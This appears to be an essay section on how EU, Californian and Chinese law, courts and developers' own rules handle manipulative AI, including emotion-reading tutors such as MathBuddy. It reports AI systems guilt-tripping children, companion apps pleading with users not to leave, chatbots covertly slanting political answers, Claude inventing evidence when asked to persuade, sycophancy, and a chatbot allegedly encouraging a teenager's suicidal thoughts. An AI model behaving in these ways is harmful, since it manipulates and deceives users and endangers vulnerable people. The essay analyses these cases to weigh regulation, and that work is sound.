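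A manipulative AI system can also escape this ban if its result is good. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It considers significant harm unlikely, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. By the same reasoning, a tutor could probably manipulate a pupil into loving mathematics without breaking the ban, as long as the pupil was no worse off, though many philosophers would still say that the tutor had wronged her.

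### Exploiting a child's age

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. As with the general ban, an authority must show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system used a particular technique or impaired an informed decision, because the people this ban protects may be less able to make informed decisions. Everyone under 18 counts as a child. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, since anyone can be lonely, so a lonely adult has to rely on the general ban.

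The European Commission gives the example of an AI toy that praises children and gives them digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another example is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to make the child play compulsively. A third is a system that imitates human emotions and so encourages an unhealthy attachment, which could leave the child anxious, dependent and less practised at dealing with people. The Commission says that authorities should be cautious where the harm to children is uncertain, because a risk acceptable for adults may not be acceptable for children. Ordinary learning apps and games remain legal.

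### Three doubtful systems

The table assesses a tutor that uses guilt to keep a child practising, a companion app that tries to keep users talking when they say goodbye, and a chatbot that secretly slants its political answers. No authority has ruled on systems like these, so the assessments are only probable.

| Requirement | Guilt-inducing tutor | Clinging companion | Slanted political chatbot |
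|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Exploits the child's age | Manipulative if it pleads or claims to be hurt, less clearly if it only hints at a secret | Deceptive if its choice of facts misleads people |
| Distorted behaviour | She practises when she would have stopped | The user stays when she wanted to leave | The user votes differently |
| Impaired decision | Not required for a child | Debatable, because she can see the plea | Likely if she doesn't know about the slant |
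| Significant harm | Unlikely, unless she becomes anxious or loses sleep | Unlikely from one goodbye, possible if she becomes dependent | Very hard to show |

The guilt-inducing tutor would probably be legal under Article 5 if it only made a girl feel bad for a few evenings and do an extra page of algebra. It could be illegal if she became afraid to stop. The Commission lists anxiety, lost sleep and dependence among the harms that addictive designs can cause in children. But a parent who complained would have to connect these harms to the tutor, and the girl might also be worrying about exams or a quarrel with a friend. The company isn't responsible for causes outside the system that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

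In the goodbye experiments, the companion's most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer than a kind farewell did, which is hardly a significant harm. A case based on months of such replies would be stronger. The Commission describes an illegal companion app, which makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour, and a legal one, which is designed to seem human and keep people more engaged but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment. Most real companions probably fall between the two. A company could defend itself by citing the month-long trial in which a chatbot's friendliness had no clear effect on people's emotional health.

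The political chatbot is the clearest example of questionable conduct that the threshold can allow. It might use only true statements, though the EU's highest court has held in a consumer case that accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way. In the covert persuasion experiment, slanted answers about social media changed people's beliefs. But a voter who picks a different candidate hasn't suffered an injury, an illness or a financial loss. The Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as an addition to individual harm, so even an altered election result might not qualify.

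The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the heaviest fines. Other laws can deal with milder cases. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so it may be a better way to challenge a companion chatbot that discourages users from leaving and then sells them extra messages. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface designs on online platforms, though some chatbots aren't part of a platform. Separate rules require political advertisements to be labelled. A company that slants its own chatbot for ideological reasons, without selling anything or taking money from a campaign, may not be covered by any of these rules.

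Researchers can still study manipulation, because the Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission mentions experiments on how people respond to deceptive AI as an example. The exclusion for product development also lets a company test manipulative features in the laboratory, but it doesn't cover tests on people in real-world conditions.

### A tutor that reads pupils' faces

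By contrast, an authority can enforce the ban on inferring emotions in schools without showing that anyone was manipulated or harmed. The ban covers schools, universities and vocational training, whether online or in person, as well as workplaces. The Act's introduction justifies it on the grounds that the technology is unreliable and that schools and employers have power over people.

The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or typing rhythm. Software may detect that a pupil is smiling, but may not infer that she is happy. A school may track pupils' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to measure their anxiety, interest or attention. What a pupil writes isn't biometric data, so a tutor may infer from the words "I'm too stupid for this" that she is upset.

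Schools may use AI to read emotions for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. They can allow a system that helps an autistic pupil, but not general monitoring of pupils' wellbeing or a system for spotting depression or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Trainee actors and teachers may practise with emotion-reading software if the results can't affect their assessment.

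Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025), in *MathBuddy*, describe a research tutor that would run into this ban although its purpose is kind. It is meant to notice when a learner is struggling emotionally and encourage her. One model looks for boredom or engagement in what she types, while other software classifies her expression through a webcam as happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted or neutral. To decide which expression has dominated since her last message, the system gives each one a score:

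score = seconds it lasted × 2^(−seconds since it ended / 120)

A frown that lasted 10 seconds but ended two minutes ago scores 5, while a smile that lasted 6 seconds and has just ended scores 6, so the system would count the learner as happy. It then combines the results from her face and her text into a single positive, negative or neutral emotion. If only one source is neutral, the system ignores it. If the two conflict, it uses whichever has the higher confidence. The system then instructs the language model to challenge a learner in a good mood and motivate one in a bad mood.

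Kar and colleagues tested MathBuddy on 30 people aged 15 to 55, who each used it with and without the emotional adjustments. They generally rated it higher with the adjustments. Their positive expressions also lasted slightly longer, averaging 1.14 seconds instead of 0.93 (p = 0.046), but this is weak evidence because it was one of three comparisons. Participants took mathematics tests before and after, but the main results don't include any gain in scores.

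Participants also corrected the system's record of their emotions, which had been right 60% of the time. It recognised nearly all the negative moments but only 15% of the neutral ones, because it was designed to favour any sign of emotion over none. A pupil quietly thinking could therefore get encouragement she didn't need. These errors support the lawmakers' concern about reliability.

The research exclusion probably covers the experiment. But a school in the EU that required pupils to use MathBuddy with the webcam on would almost certainly break the law, even if the pupils liked it. The ban would not apply if a pupil chose to use it at home without her school's involvement. The company would then have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which will apply to such products from December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

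A school could avoid the problem by using only the text, though it is unclear how much it would lose by doing so. Kar and colleagues tested the text-only approach with LearnLM, the Google model from the British tutoring trial. Another AI model compared LearnLM's replies with reference replies from a tutoring dataset. With a simple prompt, the AI judge preferred LearnLM's replies 59% of the time without emotional information and 82% of the time with it. With a more detailed prompt, the figure was 46% either way, so good teaching instructions may matter more than guesses about mood.

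The two bans can thus have the strange result that a school is allowed to use a tutor that makes pupils feel guilty, but not one that scans their faces to see whether they need encouragement. The emotion ban is easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether a tutor uses a webcam much more easily than whether it caused a child significant harm.

### Companion chatbots and the courts

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and imposes more specific duties. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind her at least every three hours that it isn't human and that she should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses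 or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These duties are easier to check than a ban on manipulation, but a chatbot can meet them all and still plead with a user to stay. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that cover how users end a conversation. A companion service would have to offer an easy way to exit and stop when a user asks to leave. Users would also see a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft prohibits emotional manipulation and services designed to replace human relationships. Enforcing the rule on leaving would not require proof of psychological harm. An inspector could say goodbye to an app a few hundred times and count the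 replies that discourage leaving, as the researchers did in their audit of companion apps.

In the United States, families have also gone to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so it won't produce a verdict on whether the design was at fault. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility.

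Such lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, which could show whether anyone designed or noticed the behaviour. But families usually sue only after a catastrophe, and a pupil whom an AI tutor has flattered for a year has no comparable injury to take to court.

### What developers promise

Developers' own rules have no such threshold. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic considers it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. The company also wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is useful to them and not out of compulsion. The guilt-inducing tutor and the clinging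 companion would both break these rules, even if they harmed nobody.

OpenAI publishes similar guidance in its Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, since revised, it instructed models not to steer users towards an agenda by using psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or emphasising some points selectively. This instruction describes the slanted political chatbot better than anything in Article 5 does.

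These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after Anthropic published the constitution, yet in the conspiracy experiments it was mostly willing to invent evidence. The researchers had asked it to persuade people, so the result doesn't show how Claude behaves in ordinary use, but an unscrupulous operator could ask it to do the same.

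Companies largely check themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing how often it found Claude to be sycophantic, but it chose the measure and the conversations to examine. Outsiders can test a public chatbot with invented users, though they can't see private conversations or most operators' system prompts. They also can't sue a company for falling short of its own ideals unless it has misled customers about its product or broken some other law.

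### Whether labels and warnings protect people

Many of these rules rely on telling people something, usually that they are talking to an AI. This would prevent some deceptions, such as the invented trauma counsellor in the Reddit experiment, but it doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no clear difference, although nearly everyone believed them. In Tomaino's studies, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, so a label could sometimes weaken their resistance.

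A warning about bias tells people more, but may not help either. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. Their own opinions moved towards that side, and most didn't notice the bias. Warning them before they wrote, or telling them afterwards, did not reduce the effect. People who know that an assistant is biased still have to spot the bias in each suggestion and work out what they would have written without it.

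A warning may work better if it appears at the moment of manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* cites research in which people seldom detected a chatbot's manipulative messages, but were less likely to comply when a warning appeared just in time. This is a single finding. A company that profits from the manipulation has little reason to add the warning, so someone else, such as a school or a phone maker, might have to provide it.

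EU law doesn't treat disclosure as a complete defence. The European Commission says labels can reduce the risk of deception, but a labelled chatbot can still break the ban if it distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. That seems right given these experiments. It matters especially for children, who may know that a tutor is a machine and still not want to make it sad.
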